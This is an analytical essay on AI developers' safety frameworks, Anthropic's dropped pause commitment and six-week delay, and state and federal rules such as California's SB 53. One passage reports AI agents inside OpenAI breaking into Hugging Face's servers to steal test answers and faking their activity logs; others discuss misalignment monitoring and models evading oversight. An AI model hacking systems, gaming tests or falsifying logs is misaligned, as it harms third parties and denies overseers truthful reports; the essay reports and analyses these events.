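Finally, Anthropic doubted that any company could build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that the highest security standard it described, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining its higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

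Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, also pointed out that under the old one, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic into a very expensive slowdown. By Gallagher's account, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A strict promise can therefore make a company less honest about danger, much as a duty to report bad test results can discourage a chemical company from testing.

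### Did the old promises constrain anyone?

Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher, they argued that training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing companies who fund this will not accept commitments that get in the way of returns. Even a company that initially cares about safety would have to behave like its competitors to keep its funding.

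Their prediction was right about Anthropic's pause commitment. It also points to a basic weakness in any pause commitment with an exception for competition. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the developer, usually because competitors would carry on, and that is when the exception applies.

Still, the promises seem to have constrained at least one company. Anthropic had committed itself to specific safeguards under its own level 3 standard, and it delivered them. It built automatic filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the full set of safeguards into use in May 2025. Anthropic says it did this sooner because of its policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. This evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which might have built the filters anyway to avoid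 a scandal.

Anthropic also says it could meet level 3 at a reasonable cost, which may be why it kept its promise at that level. It removed the pause commitment before reaching the higher levels, where it might be impossible for one company to build the safeguards alone. It acknowledges that it had not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it stops while less careful developers push ahead. Nobody can know whether it would have kept its word in that situation. Williams and Freund thought a pause was unlikely even under the old policy.

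They were still concerned about the change. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would once have meant publicly breaking a promise, which could have brought scrutiny from the press and regulators. Now Anthropic can acknowledge a high risk in a published report and release the model anyway. A pause would also have been a convincing warning to governments, because the company would have given up so much to make it. Other companies could also treat Anthropic's retreat as permission to weaken their own promises.

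On balance, though, Williams and Freund preferred the new policy. They saw three options for a company that could not meet its own standard: stop and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. Using the exception would give the company a reason to play down how much risk its models added. They thought the third option was the most honest, though some people had lost trust in Anthropic because the company had let them believe that the original promise was binding.

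Gallagher gives examples of companies that kept a written rule but avoided its consequences. In August 2025, for example, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company said the limit did not apply to a model made for coding.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity ability. Critics argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its instructions. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. No outside body could settle the question before the release.

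At some companies, it is also unclear who could order a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that outsiders cannot tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised the statement, whose signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and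 the psychologist Steven Pinker.

The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead. The statement is good evidence that people had lost trust in the company, but it adds little to what was already known about the company's conduct. It is also not fully independent of the Future of Life Institute's criticism, because the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed it.

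### Anthropic's six-week delay

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had voluntarily slowed down. The announcement followed up a September essay that had called for slower progress across the industry. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

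Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay is evidence that competition doesn't rule out every voluntary slowdown. Anthropic gave up time and reassigned staff when no rule required it to. But the delay was much easier to accept than the pause Anthropic had promised in 2023. The company chose when to delay and for how long, set no public test that would extend the delay, and continued its other research. Amodei still described a full pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

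In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its modelling that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low partly because a company can keep improving its methods and existing models while a large training run waits.

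Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company continues the practice. The table gives the project's median estimates for waiting periods kept in place throughout the rapid progress it expects.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
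|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests making law | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These numbers are highly uncertain because they depend on a forecast of how AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project also favours a much longer pause, so it had little reason to overstate the effect of Anthropic's delay. Even if its estimate is ten times too low, six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by less than a month.

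The announcement does not restore the old commitment either, because Anthropic can end the delay, or decline to repeat it, without breaking a promise. Outsiders do have one more example of its conduct to help them predict how it will act when a model seems dangerous.

### Why it is hard to stop together

If no company wants to stop alone, they could all stop at once. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers all depend on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. None of the companies has offered to stop first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

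Verification is difficult because most of the relevant work happens in private. Anthropic admits in its policy that it often won't know whether its competitors' safeguards meet its conditions. Inspectors might be able to detect a large training run because it needs so much computing power. But if the AI Futures Project is right that stopping pretraining alone barely slows progress, they would also have to monitor research, smaller experiments and improvements to existing models.

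Amodei suggests giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could discover a secret project more easily than a visiting inspector, much as the engineers stationed at Peach Bottom learned about the sleeping operators. But they would have to be present at every important developer, including foreign ones.

Amodei estimates that American companies are in most cases no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, a two-year pause by American companies alone would leave them at least a year behind, unless China also slowed down or export controls on chips held it back. Amodei concludes that the United States should slow down without stopping, maintain the controls and seek cooperation with China on safety. Lifland starts from the same short lead but thinks American companies should pause AI research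 as soon as possible, because it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. In Lifland's view, a pause would buy time and show China that the companies are serious about a deal. If China then refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland thinks the companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Neither plan has been tried. Amodei's could leave too little time to solve the safety problems if they are as hard as Lifland believes. Lifland's would give up part of the American lead to send a signal that China might ignore.

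American competition law is another obstacle to a pause. A company can usually slow down on its own, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break the law, even with good motives. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, which had absorbed xAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Similar public statements by executives are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. But the suit shows that companies can face legal costs before they have agreed on anything.

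Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work did not have to wait for one. They may both be right, since exchanging test methods is much less likely to harm customers than agreeing not to release a product. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies which safety discussions are acceptable, but such guidance would probably not protect companies that agreed to stop training.

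The companies would not need to agree among themselves if a law imposed the same limits on all of them. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing too little to promote such laws, given its own argument that no company could solve the problem alone. Amodei's November essay partly addresses their criticism by proposing legislation that would include speed limits on the most advanced development.

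### What the companies kept

Companies have mostly kept the parts of their frameworks that do not require them to pause. They still test models for dangerous capabilities, publish system cards, and let some outsiders examine their work. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks by mid-2026, and it credited OpenAI with strong external testing. Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). This voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

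Testing and reporting take staff time and sometimes embarrass the company. But it can do both while it trains its next model, and good results help it sell the current one. If it paused training for six months, it could lose its position in the market.

Companies in a hurry can fail to keep even the easier promises. Google had committed to new safety evaluations whenever an update added "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Gallagher reports that Google first said its earlier evaluations still applied, then said it had done more tests and was satisfied that the release was safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week, and it had a separate model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

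Anthropic expanded its reporting in its 2026 policy, which requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company is going ahead. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading developer that did this in a structured way. But Anthropic still writes the reports and decides what to leave out of the public version. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed information that a safety researcher would consider important.

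On 20 October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of one such report, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

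METR could not establish with much confidence that the risk was low. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not sure that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which outsiders could not have learned from the published report alone.

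METR, then called ARC Evals, gave Anthropic substantial advice on the 2023 version of its policy. This does not seem to have softened METR's review, but METR could only publish its doubts. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead.

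## Does writing a voluntary framework into law preserve it?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The developers still decide most of what they promise in it, so they can no longer abandon their frameworks altogether, but they can make weak commitments at the outset or loosen strong ones later.

### From pledge to legal duty in California

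California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, built on what companies were already doing. Legislators wrote in its findings that the major developers had made it an industry best practice to publish a framework, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

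SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards it will then apply, the protection of model weights and the use of outside assessors. The company decides what each approach is, so a framework that promised to consult outside experts "when we judge it useful" would still describe an approach to outside assessment.

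The company must then do what it wrote. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, the company has 24 hours to tell the authorities. It may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation. Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

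Legislators softened the bill before they passed it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made the assessments of internal models confidential, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Legislators also added a requirement to hire outside evaluators in July 2025, but removed it before the final version.

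*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found the same pattern elsewhere. The strictest state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. This helps explain why voluntary frameworks became law so quickly, but it also means that a company already following its framework had little to change.

### The New York and European versions

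New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Once amended, it covered the same developers as SB 53 and had also lost its requirement for outside evaluation. It has no protection for whistleblowers, but it gives companies less time to report incidents than SB 53 does.

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must evaluate their models, manage the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out in detail how to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the act.

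| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that trigger the main safety duties | Above 10²⁶ operations, from a developer with over $500 million in revenue | The same | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the EU's AI Office |
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Submit to the AI Office and follow; publish a summary where necessary |
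| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose whether the company used it | Disclose whether the company used it | Required, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
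| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

The difference in thresholds affects how many models are covered. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that only three models had passed 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, while about fifteen more had passed 10²⁵. On those figures, SB 53 would cover two companies. The true number is almost certainly higher, because developers seldom publish how much computing they use, and the law also counts computing used to refine a model after its initial training. Anthropic, which is not one of those two, has published a framework to comply with SB 53.

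The European code also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. It requires outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Industry representatives said this requirement went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who led the group drafting the code's technical safety measures, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

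Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission has said that signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The combination of benefits for signatories and a law that applies even to those who refuse may explain why so many leading developers signed a code that some of them had criticised. The European arrangement is also harder for outsiders to follow. For example, Mistral had published no framework by June 2026, but it may have given one to the AI Office privately.

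### Can Washington override the states?

President Trump's administration has tried several ways to remove state AI laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them and dropped it. That September, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, opened an inquiry into whether it could override state AI laws. Twenty-four state attorneys general objected, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). An executive order in December set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened some federal funding for states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national law to replace the states' rules.

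An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The administration needs Congress, a court ruling or an agency with the necessary authority. A clause in SB 53 also makes it yield to any federal law that overrides it, so Congress could end California's scheme without mentioning it.

California was still implementing the law in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) offered the state detailed advice on how to do so. By then Illinois had joined California and New York (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and it went further than either by requiring outside evaluation. These laws support frameworks more firmly than the federal purchasing rule supported gene-synthesis screening, because a new president cannot withdraw them with a signature. But a company deciding how much to spend on compliance still has to guess how long the laws will last.

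### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks came in February 2026, soon after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards that its framework required for a model rated "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

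The argument depends on the row for models with High cybersecurity ability in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column lists the safeguards these models need, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The column beside it describes the danger that models could get around OpenAI's own monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

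The Midas Project read the list of safeguards literally, as requiring protection against misalignment for every High model before OpenAI used it widely inside the company. OpenAI read the requirement as applying only to models that met the condition about autonomy, and said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not meet it.

OpenAI had explained its interpretation in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it called the wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions. It also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. US government testers with early access saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours on difficult cybersecurity tasks. This gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, though it doesn't show that the model could run a cyberattack without human direction.

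More damagingly, OpenAI also admitted that its after-the-fact monitoring of how staff used the model would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI probably did not meet its own requirement.

The plain wording favours the Midas Project. OpenAI's reading relies on a condition from a different column, though that column explains the danger and is a reasonable place to look for the safeguard's purpose. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also found the text unambiguous, but Encode had sponsored SB 53 and so had an interest in seeing it enforced. The Midas Project added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

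OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Only the attorney general can bring a case to settle whether OpenAI complied. The decision whether to do so could matter beyond this model, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers what companies say, not whether they follow their frameworks. A court could therefore find that OpenAI had not complied even if it accepted that the company sincerely believed it had.

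### Firmer promises or vaguer ones?

In February 2026, OpenAI had to defend its reading of one table as a matter of law. A year earlier, the Midas Project could only have embarrassed the company. A company that announced safety tests it never ran would now risk a penalty for a misleading statement, as well as bad publicity. The duty to follow a framework therefore gives a company more reason to keep the promises it has already made there.

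Writing a voluntary framework into law weakens it when the company writes the framework itself. OpenAI's lawyers have learned that an unqualified line in a table can lead to an accusation of lawbreaking, and the clarification the company promised would narrow the requirement. Phrases like "may consider" are much safer for a company to publish.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes the compliance document as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The more detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has no legal duty to follow. Two months later, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from that policy.

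The separation isn't complete, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. Anthropic could be liable if it falsely claimed to have safeguards under its voluntary policy. But a company that sincerely promises something and later changes its mind has probably not made a false statement, so the prohibition covers descriptions of current practice better than promises about the future.

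A developer can also easily change the framework that SB 53 requires. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Suppose a company's framework requires a four-week outside test before release, and a rival launches a competing model on 1 March. The company could delete the requirement on 2 March, release its own model on 3 March and publish the new framework and its reasons by 1 April. Critics could argue that the old framework still applied until the company published the new one, and the law does not clearly settle the point.

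A $1 million penalty is also small for these companies. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, a rate that would bring in $1 million in less than half an hour. The maximum European fine for a company with that revenue would be about $600 million. A large developer might still care about a Californian penalty, since an official finding that it broke its safety promises could worry its business customers and help people who sue it.

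ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Codex dispute began when a watchdog read a document that OpenAI had chosen to make unusually candid. If OpenAI had left out the note about ambiguous wording, outsiders would have had much less information.

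SB 53 lets companies write their own rules, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that its lack of detail may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* similarly praises the law for leaving room to experiment. A law that had fixed the biological tests of 2023 would have required companies to keep running tests that their models now pass easily. This is a reason for legislators not to choose the tests, but it doesn't explain why companies should also decide whether they have followed their own rules. Illinois has separated these decisions by requiring an outside evaluator.

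### An incident too small to report

A hack in the summer of 2026 tested the law's reporting rules. AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents faked parts of their activity logs. On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

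Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that harms one company can fall outside all of these categories and still be the incident a regulator would most want to know about, because it shows what could go wrong on a larger scale.

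OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by late August it was asking California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 29 September the attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable". The investigation may draw on several laws, so its outcome will be only limited evidence about SB 53. But the investigation gives the state a way to see internal records that no voluntary scheme could have forced OpenAI to produce.

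### A voluntary framework backed by export controls

The federal government chose a different mix of voluntary and compulsory measures. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws without human help. The White House then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, CSIS reports. But the executive order issued in June created only a "voluntary framework", under which companies can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it. The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement.

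On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and could not restore them until 1 July. A company with customers around the world can't easily check each user's citizenship, which may be why Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

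Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. No published rule requires a developer to get permission before selling a new model, but a developer that ignores the voluntary review now knows that the government can take its best product off the market. If a withdrawal would cost $500 million, and skipping the review made withdrawal 10 percentage points more likely, a developer should be willing to spend up to $50 million on cooperating.

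Ordinary licensing usually comes with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A developer has a strong reason to please the government but may not know how. In California, by contrast, the duties are public, but a large developer can easily afford the penalty.

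High participation in the federal framework would be poor evidence that voluntary review works without a threat. Companies could also become less cooperative if a court limited the use of export controls against AI models or a new administration stopped using them this way.

### What would show that the law changed conduct?

Researchers could test the law's effect by scoring the frameworks again on the criteria that Stelling and colleagues applied in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. If companies have since replaced firm commitments with "may" and "as appropriate", the law may have encouraged vagueness. But competition was already leading companies to weaken their promises to pause, so lower scores alone would not show that the law was responsible.

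Comparing companies inside and outside the law will be difficult because the same few American developers fall under almost all of these rules, and those outside them are mostly Chinese or much smaller. Researchers could instead test whether a company keeps the promises in its legal framework more often than the ones it makes elsewhere. This would bring back self-selection in another form, because the promises a company puts in the legal document will tend to be the ones it finds easiest to keep.

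The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is a chance to see how companies make that choice. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies would have to make the accord's commitments more specific. If a company copied the accord's promise of independent audits into its Californian framework, the promise would become enforceable. Leaving it out would suggest that the company wanted to remain free to drop the promise.

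From January 2027, California will publish yearly summaries of incident reports and whistleblowers' complaints. A low number of incidents will be hard to interpret, since the Hugging Face hack would not have counted as one. A legal duty to file can also produce a great deal of unusable data, as happened with the French nanomaterials register.

The most convincing evidence would be a release that a company delayed or changed because its framework required it to, despite competitive pressure not to. A company's own account of such a decision would be weak evidence, as DuPont's was for its iron particles. Internal records would be much stronger, especially if they showed that managers wanted to go ahead but lawyers or safety staff stopped them by citing the legal duty. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, and the attorney general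 can demand other records in an investigation. In Illinois, outside evaluators may be able to see whether a failed test delayed a release or only led to a revised framework.
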